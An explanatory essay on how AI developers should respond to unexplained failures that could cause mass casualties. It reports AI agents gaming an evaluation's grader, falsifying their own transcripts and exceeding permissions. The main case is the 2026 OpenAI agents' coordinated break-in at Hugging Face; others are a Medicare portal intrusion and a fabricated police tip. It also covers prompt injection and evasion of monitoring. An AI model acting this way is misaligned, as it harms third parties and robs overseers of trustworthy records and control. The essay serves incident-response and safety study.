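# Responding to unexplained AI failures that could cause mass casualties

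## What an unexplained AI failure is and what a default rule settles

Incident response is what an organisation does when its computer systems break down or come under attack. People notice the problem, limit it, tell whoever needs to know and restore the systems. Companies that build and run artificial intelligence have adopted the same methods, but they face an added difficulty. A capable AI system can cause harm because it malfunctioned, because somebody attacked or abused it, or because it did something nobody had told it to do, and the people in charge may not learn which for some time. An *unexplained failure* is a malfunction, outage or data transfer whose cause they have not established when they must choose a response. A *default rule* is an instruction, fixed in advance, for what to do until they establish the cause.

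The question matters most for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much the same loose sense. California's law instead defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. Training adjusts a very long list of numbers, the *model weights*, and for practical purposes the finished list is the model. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model on other machines, away from the developer's filters and records. This is why developers worry so much about *exfiltration*, the unauthorised transfer of data or weights out of the system that holds them.

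An *agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with limited human supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can edit files or fill in forms, two examples that the law firm Reed Smith draws from government guidance of May 2026.

### The dark monitor and the unknown transfer

Suppose a company runs a frontier model that can do advanced biology work, such as planning experiments, troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and reasoning about what a change to a virus would do. Customers use the model, and so do the company's own scientists, partly through agents that have access to the company's computers.

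One night, the software that records what people ask the model, what it answers and what its agents do stops working for forty minutes. At three in the morning, an engineer checks the network logs, which a separate system keeps, and finds that a large amount of data went to an address nobody at the company recognises during the gap. The data was encrypted, so the logs show only its size and destination. Judging by the size, it could be a copy of the model's weights or a backup. The model is answering questions normally, and nobody is known to be ill.

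Four explanations are open, and they call for different things.

The failure may be an ordinary fault, in which a software update crashed the monitor and a nightly backup ran to a new storage provider whose address nobody had entered in the register. The right response would then be to restart the monitor, confirm the backup with the storage provider, and correct the register. Switching off the model would interrupt customers' service without protecting anyone.

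The failure may be an attack or some other *misuse*, meaning harmful use of the system by a person, whether an outsider, a customer or an insider. Someone with a stolen password or a job at the company may have turned off the monitor and copied the weights. In that case it helps to cancel passwords, preserve evidence, ask whoever operates the receiving address to freeze the data, and call the police, because switching off the company's own model won't stop a copy running elsewhere. It also helps to tell few people, since the thief could be on the night shift. Alternatively, a customer may have used the forty minutes to get help with a pathogen, in which case the transfer is a distraction and the urgent job is to find the customer.

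The failure may be an *uninstructed action*, one that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the AI system to take. In that case, an agent would have disabled the monitor and sent the data itself. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls the extreme form loss of control, where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes British government tests in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, with some safeguards deliberately off. Responders to an uninstructed action need to stop the agent, pause others like it and look for anything it left behind to restart itself. They also need to choose their helpers carefully, since it would be quick and natural but unwise to ask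 another copy of the same model to read the logs.

The cause may also be a mixture, in which a fault makes it possible for a person or an AI agent to do harm. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, describes a real case at the developer Anthropic. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. The models then acted on real systems. Mixtures are awkward to investigate because finding one cause looks like the end of the inquiry. If the engineer finds the crashed update at four o'clock, she has explained the dark monitor but not the transfer.

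The boundaries between these causes are not always clear. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that an agent reads, and the agent then does the damage with its own tools. US agencies addressed this case in voluntary practices published on 16 October 2026. They count the agent as instructed, so the case falls outside what they call a "control incident", according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The distinction is sensible because a hostile document requires a different remedy from an agent that departs from its task unprompted, but the network log would look the same in both cases.

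*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) shows most clearly how much the right response depends on the cause. It separates accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that operators can reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading. For adversarial cases, it recommends measures that stay in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting them early would bring back the original danger. The two recommendations conflict on when to restart, and the framework doesn't cover detection or verification. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of incident she is facing therefore can't tell which recommendation to follow.

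### The ordinary order of response

Responders can fall back on a standard sequence of stages, which are prepare, detect, contain, recover and report. The October 2026 practices use the same stages but call the third "respond". The practices come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, together with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

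To prepare for a failure, operators give each agent only the access it needs and block every network address that isn't on a permitted list. If properly enforced, such a list would have stopped the transfer in the invented case, whatever caused it, unless somebody or something had tampered with the list as well. Operators also decide in advance who may disconnect or shut down equipment. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the general NIST guide on which the October practices build, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) advise organisations to write down which roles have that authority.

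Detection means watching for unexpected activity, using logs that the agents cannot alter. In the invented case, the monitor itself failed. Under the October practices, operators should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for misbehaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company with a strict policy of that sort might have halted the model within a minute or two of the monitor's failure, before anyone knew of a transfer.

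*Containment* stops an incident from spreading before responders know or remove its cause. Responders halt the affected agents, cancel exposed passwords and save the evidence, including the weights and the logs. Recovery follows and should not start early. The National Law Review lists the checks: rebuilding from versions known to be good, confirming that monitors and shutdown controls work, and showing that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. Replaying requires a record of the agent's actions, and a record with forty minutes missing is a poor basis for that last check. Reporting runs alongside all the other stages and goes to the people whose systems were harmed, the government and sometimes the public.

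The cause matters early in this sequence. Nelson and colleagues count any event with a negative consequence as an "adverse event" regardless of cause, including power failures, but their guide covers only cybersecurity events, and they say further analysis is often needed to tell whether such an event is an incident. NIST may soon divide its documents by type of cause. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That is a reasonable way to organise a manual, but the engineer would not know which part applies to an unexplained failure.

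*AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds existing response models poorly tailored to frontier AI. It calls for tested playbooks that specify, among other things, when to revoke customers' access or return to an earlier version of a model. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that when responders cannot see why an AI system behaved as it did, they may fail to grasp how far the damage reaches and suspend far more than they need to.

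### Mass-casualty potential before anyone is hurt

Nobody in the invented case has been hurt, but the failure could still be linked to mass casualties, so it helps to distinguish three conditions. *Harm done* means that people are dead, sick or injured. *Harm threatened* means that something has happened which puts a particular harm within reach, such as a stranger obtaining the weights or a customer obtaining a recipe. *Capability to harm* means only that the system could contribute to a disaster, either through somebody's use of it or through its own actions. The biology model already had that capability the day before the failure, when everything worked.

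Even whether a model could help cause mass casualties is partly a matter of judgement. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is a weaker finding than showing that the models would help.

The dark monitor is alarming because it may have moved the company from capability to threat, and no one can tell whether it has. A failure has mass-casualty potential, then, when at least one explanation that hasn't been ruled out leads by a credible route to a large number of deaths. On this definition, the potential can disappear when the storage provider calls back and confirms the backup, even though only our knowledge has changed. The definition also doesn't require any deaths to have been counted, which matters in biology,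 where the injuries might come months later and far away. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that developers may see the weights leave their systems, or see the model assist with a weapon, without being able to see what follows outside those systems.

California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the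 control of its developer or user.

The definition sets a clear casualty threshold, and because it covers risks, it can apply before any harm occurs. It specifies how severe the outcome must be, but on likelihood it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". It also covers only certain causes, so an ordinary outage that killed sixty hospital patients would exceed the threshold but fall outside the definition.

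The law's reporting duty is much less forward-looking. It applies to a "critical safety incident", and AGORA's copy of the text gives four types. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and so does loss of control. The third type is harm to people or property from a catastrophic risk that has come true. Only the fourth can arise before any harm has happened. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Legislators chose to make the duty this narrow. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists the limit to incidents that actually result in harm among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. Whether the company must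 report a failure can therefore depend on its cause, which is still unknown. If a thief took the weights at 3 a.m. and no harm has yet come of it, the company has no critical safety incident to report, but if an agent switched off the monitor by deceiving the company, it may well have one.

Gomez and colleagues would escalate sooner. In their scheme, weapons assistance, weight exfiltration or loss of developer control triggers escalation whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. They justify this where there is little time to intervene, where severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and where no single party can see both the danger and its results. The invented case clearly meets the third condition and perhaps the first. The second is hard to judge without knowing the cause. Their scheme also begins by filtering incidents by whether AI was a causal factor. Although they allow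 for degrees of confidence, a crashed monitor and an unidentified transfer would be hard to classify there too.

### What to assume, whom to tell, what to stop

A default rule has to settle what to assume about the cause, whom to tell and what to stop. In the invented case, one can easily decide whom to tell and what to stop without first deciding what happened.

Take the telling. The company could ring an authority at once and report a forty-minute gap in monitoring, a transfer of a certain size, the destination address, and a cause it does not yet know. Every item is true whichever explanation turns out to be right. California's reporting procedure leaves room for this kind of modesty. A developer gives the date, a short and plain description, whether the incident involved internal use, and the reasons it qualifies, and may amend the report later. (Explaining why it qualifies does bring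 the cause back in, for the reason just given. When the legal clock starts is a separate matter.)

The same company could instead assume that someone on its staff is a thief, tell only a small circle so as not to warn the thief, and stop nothing so that it can catch the next attempt. This policy has some merit against petty fraud, but with a biology model it means leaving a possible danger running and people outside the company unwarned for the sake of an arrest.

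Assuming something can mean believing it or only acting as if it were true. People who leave a building when the alarm rings need not believe there is a fire. The *presumption of misuse* is a default rule that treats an unexplained failure as deliberate human wrongdoing until evidence shows otherwise. It could require people to believe there was wrongdoing or only to act as if there were, and the difference matters a good deal. In May 2026 guidance quoted by the software vendor TinyFish, six national cybersecurity agencies recommend a different assumption. They tell organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and to plan for containment and reversibility. This is advice about design, so the engineer cannot conclude from it that an agent sent the data.

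The company can stop some or all of the system's activity. It can block the unknown address, cut all outgoing traffic, pause the agents while the model goes on answering questions, or switch everything off. Some of these steps make sense under all four explanations. Blocking the address does little harm if the transfer was a backup and may prevent further loss if it was a theft. Saving the logs and bringing in a second person are just as safe, and the company can do both without a theory of the cause.

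The hard decision is whether to switch off the model. Doing so is right if an agent is acting outside its limits, does little if a thief already has the weights, and is an expensive mistake if a software update crashed. A default rule that doesn't assume a cause must still settle whether to switch the model off, and the company must follow that decision until someone finds out what happened.

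## How the cause of an AI failure is found and how long it takes

The engineer with the dark monitor has a network log that shows the size and destination of a transfer, and four explanations fit both. She needs other records to work out which explanation is correct, and most of those exist only if someone arranged beforehand to keep them.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three things to look for when an agent causes harm: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The approach draws on fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from the final error back to the habits of the organisation behind it. System factors are choices that developers make in building the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as a vague request, a broken tool or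 a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent takes in information, reasons or acts.

One incident can involve all of these, so the scheme does not sort failures into faults, attacks and uninstructed actions. It suits investigators who have time and want to prevent a repeat. A responder with little time mostly wants to know whether a person is behind the failure and whether it is still happening. Both need much the same evidence. Ezell and colleagues ask for logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used.

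### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented search for a cause so far followed a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, an intruder got into one of its servers, collected passwords and keys, and moved through several internal systems. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the pattern, and the company cut off the intruder on 13 July.

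Three days later, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face publicly blamed an unknown attacker running a swarm of AI agents. The company did not know which model powered the agents. It thought the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used a freely downloadable model that had none. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

Both possibilities involve a person who wanted to get into Hugging Face's network. That was a fair reading of the evidence, because the company could see thousands of hostile actions but not where the orders came from. A developer's own test that had gone wrong would have looked the same from inside the network.

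When the investigators asked commercial models to analyse the intruder's commands, the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights that it could run on its own machines. The company says it then did in hours what would usually take days.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. In its August technical report, the company lists several signs its staff had seen before the break-in. In late May, a team noticed agent activity on an improvised message board hidden in an internal software service, as well as some internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a security alert led responders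 to the message board again, and they correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.

On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the service out. The next day, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again.

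The June responders correctly identified the test that was producing the traffic, but they did not grasp how much the agents could do by working together. OpenAI writes that the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage either. A default rule that lapsed as soon as somebody could name the system responsible would have lapsed on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

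OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the break-in on 17 July, as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates the contact to 16 July. Shortly after noon UTC on 19 July, an alert pointed to odd use of credentials inside OpenAI. About five and a half hours later, staff began stopping ExploitGym runs, though they had still seen no sign of a link to Hugging Face.

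On 20 July, responders discovered that the two companies had each been investigating part of the same incident. They had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because the intruder it was investigating had taken them. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account that the agents had used.

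OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the break-in while trying to obtain the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. A week later it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype and that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

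The fullest account of scale and motive came on 26 August from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, working with the research group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

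More surprisingly, they found that many of the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. These agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They had worked out how to produce the secret string that served as proof of success, but they assumed in their written reasoning that a checker would disqualify them for how they had got it. OpenAI had never switched on such a checker, so the effort gained them nothing.

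OpenAI's technical report, which came out the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions. Its shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), gives more space to the agents' worries about the grader. Hugging Face later reconstructed the incident and inferred that the agents were trying to cheat the evaluation (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). These accounts agree that no human ordered the break-in but differ on what the agents were trying to achieve.

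This difference can affect which response works. If the agents' goal is to get a set of answers, blocking the site that holds them removes the reason to attack. If their goal is to deceive a scorer, they will probably try other routes, including the developer's own systems. OpenAI's agents went on to attack OpenAI's research systems after losing access to Hugging Face.

### What each kind of record can show

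Investigators usually start with network and access logs, which record times, addresses, volumes and account names. Hugging Face reconstructed the break-in from more than 17,000 logged events. But an account name does not identify who or what used the account. At OpenAI, many research jobs shared one credential for the internal software service, so an entry under that credential could have come from any of a great many agents, or from a person who had obtained it.

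More than 400 people discussed gaps in AI monitoring at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's report on the workshop warns that ordinary monitoring of networks, machines and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. Participants wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", or records of what happens as an agent works through a task. An abstract in the workshop papers (NIST, 2026) lists some of the records responders should have in place before an incident, including logs of prompts and baselines that show how a model normally behaves.

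A transcript of an agent's instructions, its actions and the results that came back is the best evidence for telling misuse from uninstructed action. Using it this way is laborious, because the investigator must go through everything the agent read and find no order from an operator or an attacker before calling an action uninstructed.

At OpenAI, the humans' part in the failure was fairly simple to establish. The agents' instructions told them to use one particular flaw in the target software and nothing else. The cause is harder to determine where agents received messages from other agents, because Wijk and colleagues think some agents may have treated these as instructions. The October 2026 practices, as described by The National Law Review, cover operators and adversarial sources, but it is unclear how they apply to an agent that obeys another agent.

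Transcripts can also be false. Agents in the July incident developed a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such substitutions. Those that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but the team could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to trick the automated scorer and were not thinking of human investigators, but the substitutions could mislead investigators too. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the team had to reconstruct the order of events. It still estimated that it had a bit over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the message board.

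Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can keep this text, called the chain of thought. It can reveal something close to a motive. In one passage that OpenAI published, an agent described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, which is strong evidence against an innocent malfunction. A lack of guilty reasoning would be much weaker evidence for an innocent malfunction, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that shaped its actions. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and others in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating.

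Access to the AI's reasoning is also a problem. The operator holds it, and the victim normally sees none of it. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rarely contain it either, because companies contribute voluntarily and regard it as sensitive. Wijk and colleagues could read the reasoning in full at OpenAI but could publish only thirty raw snippets.

Preserved weights and a preserved copy of the environment allow experiments. Investigators can run the model again, change one condition and see whether the behaviour changes. In practice the behaviour may not come back. ExecutiveGov reports the basic difficulty from the NIST workshop, which is that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. In July there were further difficulties:

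- The surroundings had changed. Automatic resets wiped parts of the agents' recent history, and OpenAI's rebuild of its software service in early July cleared the first message board (although staff had preserved the old storage).
- The agents had influenced one another. A single copy of the model, running alone, would have had no message board to find and nobody to join.
- The software around the model mattered a great deal. OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get.

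An investigator who reran the model using its customer version might have seen it behave normally and started looking for a human intruder.

Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and closed it even to its own researchers. This precaution was easy to justify, but it removed one way of testing explanations.

Other organisations may hold the evidence needed to find the cause. Matching OpenAI's files with Hugging Face's records established the source of the July break-in, and in the invented case the storage provider could settle the matter with one phone call. The NIST workshop found that model providers, resellers and cloud companies often control the technical records. Participants recommended contracts that give customers audit rights and require vendors to supply evidence. MeriTalk adds that the prompts and outputs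 investigators want may contain sensitive information that somebody has a duty to protect, a difficulty that contracts won't remove.

Investigators also have to read the transcripts. There were about 1,300 from July, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in usage credits. They found that the model made errors a careful person would not have made and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident they would have caught a lie. They say an investigation on that scale would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help.

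When the records don't show the cause, responders rely on what usually causes AI failures. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95 per cent of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. That figure comes from press reports and predates modern agents, and the unintentional incidents include things like discrimination and user error, so it is a poor guide to an incident in which credentials go missing. In July it would have correctly suggested that no attacker was involved, but only by luck.

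### Detecting, explaining and notifying

Reports of slow responses to AI incidents often treat several delays as one. Time to detect runs from the event until somebody notices it. Time to explain runs from detection until somebody establishes the cause. Time to notify is how long the people affected, or an authority, wait to be told about the incident. A company can notify them before it knows the cause, and a victim may detect an incident long before the company responsible does.

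Hugging Face detected the intrusion within about two days. It took another week to learn whose agents were responsible, and the independent account of scale and motive came 44 days after the cut-off. OpenAI first saw forbidden internet access in May, nearly eight weeks before the discovery on 20 July. Most of that delay came from failing to recognise what staff had already seen. OpenAI has since begun monitoring its models' written reasoning, and believes this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

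The Australian case went differently. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past the blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the government heard nothing until 10 September, 84 days later. The government's own systems had missed the intrusion. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the notice was emailed to a public mailbox, and the agency that received it took five more days to tell the national cyber security centre.

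According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says its models were trying to look up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend". The company found no evidence that they had reached patient records, but says they did reach aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Ministers agreed that the harm was minor.

OpenAI found the breach in a review that it began after the Hugging Face incident, so it probably noticed nothing for at least the first month. The remaining seven weeks or so cover both finding the breach and telling Australia, and the split depends on when the reviewers reached it. Explaining the breach seems to have been easier than finding it, because OpenAI had the agent's records. If the company had deleted such records after thirty days, the review would have come too late to find the breach.

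In another case from 2026, detection was slow: Anthropic reportedly took about 72 days to discover that one of its models had fabricated a tip to the police. In May of that year, Google's model Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, according to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life). Google has also been criticized for delay, but without firm dates for when it discovered the intrusions and when it notified the companies, it is unclear whether the delay was in detection or notification.

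After the Hugging Face incident, METR called on companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious cases, preferably with outside researchers, The Decoder reports.

The longest of these delays matter least in deciding how long a default rule should last, because a rule about unexplained failures cannot operate until someone knows there has been a failure. In Australia, most or all of the 84 days passed before the government knew. Better monitoring and prompt notice would shorten such delays. The default rule covers the time it takes to explain a known failure, which depends on how much of an explanation the next decision requires.

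Responders can identify the responsible system within hours when one company holds all the records, as OpenAI's did on 27 June and 19 July. When the victim and the source are different organisations, about a week is more realistic, and even that relied on a lucky match between two sets of files. Establishing how many agents took part, what they were trying to do and whether they had left anything behind took more than a month, with the developer's cooperation and a great deal of computing power.

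A default rule should therefore be workable for several weeks, although its most disruptive measures may be needed only for the first hours or days. Some investigations will take months. The July investigators had transcripts, written reasoning and a willing company, but they would have none of these if a thief copied a model's weights through an encrypted connection. If the storage provider in the invented case does not answer the phone, the engineer may never learn what was in the transfer.

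## What it means to presume misuse

The engineer may never learn what was in the transfer, but the company still has to decide how to treat it. Lawyers handle this kind of uncertainty with presumptions. In many countries, a court will treat someone who has been missing for seven years as dead so that the family can settle the estate. The court can do this without a body, and the judge need not have an opinion about whether the person has actually died.

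A presumption starts from a triggering fact that people can establish now, such as a person's absence for seven years without word. Once they establish it, they treat a presumed fact as true, in this case that the person has died. A presumption must also specify who has to disprove the presumed fact and how strong the disproof must be. It must also have a consequence, which in this example is that the heirs inherit.

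"Presume misuse" specifies only the presumed fact. The rule also needs a trigger, a party responsible for disproving misuse, and a standard of disproof. In the invented case, the trigger could be the monitor going dark, the transfer, or only the two together. The company would probably have to disprove misuse, since it has the logs. The standard matters a great deal. Suppose that by morning the evidence leaves a 15 per cent chance that a person took the data. If the company only has to show that an innocent cause is more likely than not, it can drop the presumption. If it has to get the chance of misuse below, say, 5 per cent, it must keep its precautions in place. If any plausible innocent explanation will do, a crashed software update is enough, and nobody looks at the transfer again.

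### Believing it and acting on it

The more likely the engineer thinks one cause is, the less likely she must think the others are. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of an ordinary fault, all the other explanations share the remaining 30. But taking one precaution usually doesn't prevent her from taking another. She can block the address, cancel the passwords and pause the agents within a quarter of an hour, while still thinking that a software update is the most likely cause.

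If the presumption governs only how she acts, she doesn't have to change her mind. Requiring her to believe it as well would mean raising her estimate of the chance of misuse from perhaps 15 per cent to more than half on no new evidence. That would bias her reading of ambiguous records later in the night. An unfamiliar login would look sinister, and she would take a gap in the log for a cover-up when a full disk could also explain it.

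The difference also affects what the company tells other people. If the storage provider later confirms the backup, "We cannot rule out theft and have acted as if it happened" will still be true, but "Somebody has stolen our model" will turn out to be false. Eurasia Review's opinion piece similarly recommends that incident records separate observed behaviour from researchers' hypotheses about what an agent intended.

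### A presumption that American hospitals already use

The closest working model comes from health privacy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), a hospital, an insurer or one of their contractors must presume a breach when somebody acquires, sees, uses or discloses patient information in a way that the privacy rules don't permit. There are a few exceptions for honest mistakes. Otherwise the organisation can escape only by demonstrating "a low probability" that the information has been compromised. It has to assess at least four factors, and the engineer could ask the same questions about her transfer:

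- What kind of information was it, and how much? It was the weights or a backup, and the size fits both.
- Who received it? The log gives an address that nobody recognises.
- Did anyone actually acquire or view it? She can't tell.
- How far has the organisation reduced the risk since? Not at all at three in the morning, though it would count if whoever operates the address agreed to freeze the data.

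With those answers, nobody could demonstrate a low probability, so the presumption would stand. But it would be easy to lift, because one call from the storage provider would change most of the answers.

An older version of the rule, quoted by the breach-response company IDX, counted a disclosure as a breach only if it posed "a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm". A hospital that did not know what had happened to a lost file could conclude that there was no such risk and not tell its patients. Regulators changed the definition in January 2013, and a hospital in that position must now write to them.

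The hospital presumes that the information was compromised, but it doesn't have to presume wrongdoing or any other cause. *Breach Notification Rule*, a summary by the health department (HHS), defines a breach as an impermissible use or disclosure that compromises the security or privacy of the information. A burglar can cause one, and so can a nurse who faxes a chart to the wrong number.

An AI company couldn't simply copy this rule. The hospital already knows that the disclosure was improper when the presumption begins, whereas the engineer doesn't know whether anyone authorised the transfer. An AI version would need a trigger that is visible in the log, such as a transfer large enough to hold the weights going to an unregistered address. The hospital also doesn't have to switch anything off, and it has up to 60 days from discovery to notify its patients. That deadline is tolerable for a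 letter but far too slow for a stolen biology model, so an AI version would need a shorter one.

The health rule applies only to information that unauthorised people could read, so it doesn't cover a properly encrypted laptop left on a train. But in the invented case, encryption prevents the company from seeing what left its systems, and the recipient may well have the key.

A hospital can't decide by itself to hold back the letters while the police look for a culprit. It may do so only if a law enforcement official states that sending them would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security. If the statement is spoken, the delay can last at most 30 days unless the official follows up in writing. This rule is worth copying closely. An AI company that presumed theft and wanted to tell only a few people could reasonably have to ask for the same permission.

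### Four defaults for the dark monitor

Misuse isn't the only thing the company could presume, and each default sends the engineer somewhere different first.

| Default | What the engineer does first | When it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Presume misuse | Cancels passwords, limits who knows, calls the police | An agent sent the data and is still running |
| Presume uninstructed action by the AI | Stops the agents, searches for anything that could restart them, keeps the same model away from the logs | A thief has the weights and gains a night's head start |
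| Presume an ordinary fault | Restarts the monitor, checks the backup contract | The cause was anything else |
| Presume no cause and respond to possible severity | Blocks the address, saves the logs, pauses whatever could contribute to mass deaths, rings the storage provider | The cause was a fault, and customers lost a service for nothing |

Most companies presume that most outages are faults, and they are usually right. The weakness of this presumption is that overturning it requires someone to find signs of a thief or a misbehaving agent, and either may have removed those signs.

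To decide whether to presume uninstructed action, the engineer needs to know how many of the failures that look like hers came from an agent. That share could be far higher than the rate of such events across all evaluations, which is low. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the security vendor BeyondTrust, mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. But nearly all of those evaluations presumably passed without a dark monitor or a mysterious transfer.

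Presuming no cause is the default closest to the hospital rule. The company starts from the worst credible outcome and takes the steps that make it less likely, whoever or whatever is responsible. Like the other defaults, this one needs a trigger. Severity alone isn't enough, because the biology model could contribute to a disaster on any day, and the company would never be able to operate.

It also runs into trouble when precautions conflict, and they conflict most over whom to trust. A company that presumes misuse has reason to suspect the night shift and let software read the logs, while one that presumes uninstructed action has reason to suspect the software and rely on the night shift. A company that presumes neither has to guard against both. One workable answer, from the October 2026 practices described in the National Law Review, is to have humans verify the key facts and cross-check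 them with models from a different family.

### Testing the argument for misuse

The argument for singling out misuse has four premises. Attackers hide, so a lack of evidence against them is not reassuring. Early action limits the harm they can do. The developer holds the evidence, so it should have to prove the innocent explanation. If the presumption is wrong, the developer can reverse it. The conclusion is that the developer should act as if a person caused the failure until it learns otherwise.

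Because attackers hide, finding no trace of one lowers the chance of an attack only slightly. Suppose attackers caused 20 of a hundred nights like the engineer's and leave no trace four times out of five, while the other causes never leave any trace of an intruder. She would find nothing on 96 of the hundred nights, and attackers would have caused 16 of those. Finding nothing would therefore lower the chance of an attack from 20 per cent to about 17. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any skilled attacker.) This is a good reason to require strong evidence before ruling out misuse, but it is no reason to think misuse more likely than she did before she looked. Agents can also hide what they did. Those in the July incident falsified some of their own transcripts.

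Early action does limit harm, if it is early enough. Anthropic's account of the protections it introduced in May 2025 describes limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models' weights. Because the weights are large, these limits make copying them slow, which gives security systems time to detect an unusual volume of traffic and block it. Blocking it after the copy is complete recovers nothing. The block works equally well against a thief, an AI agent or a misdirected backup, so the value of acting early gives no special support to presuming a human cause.

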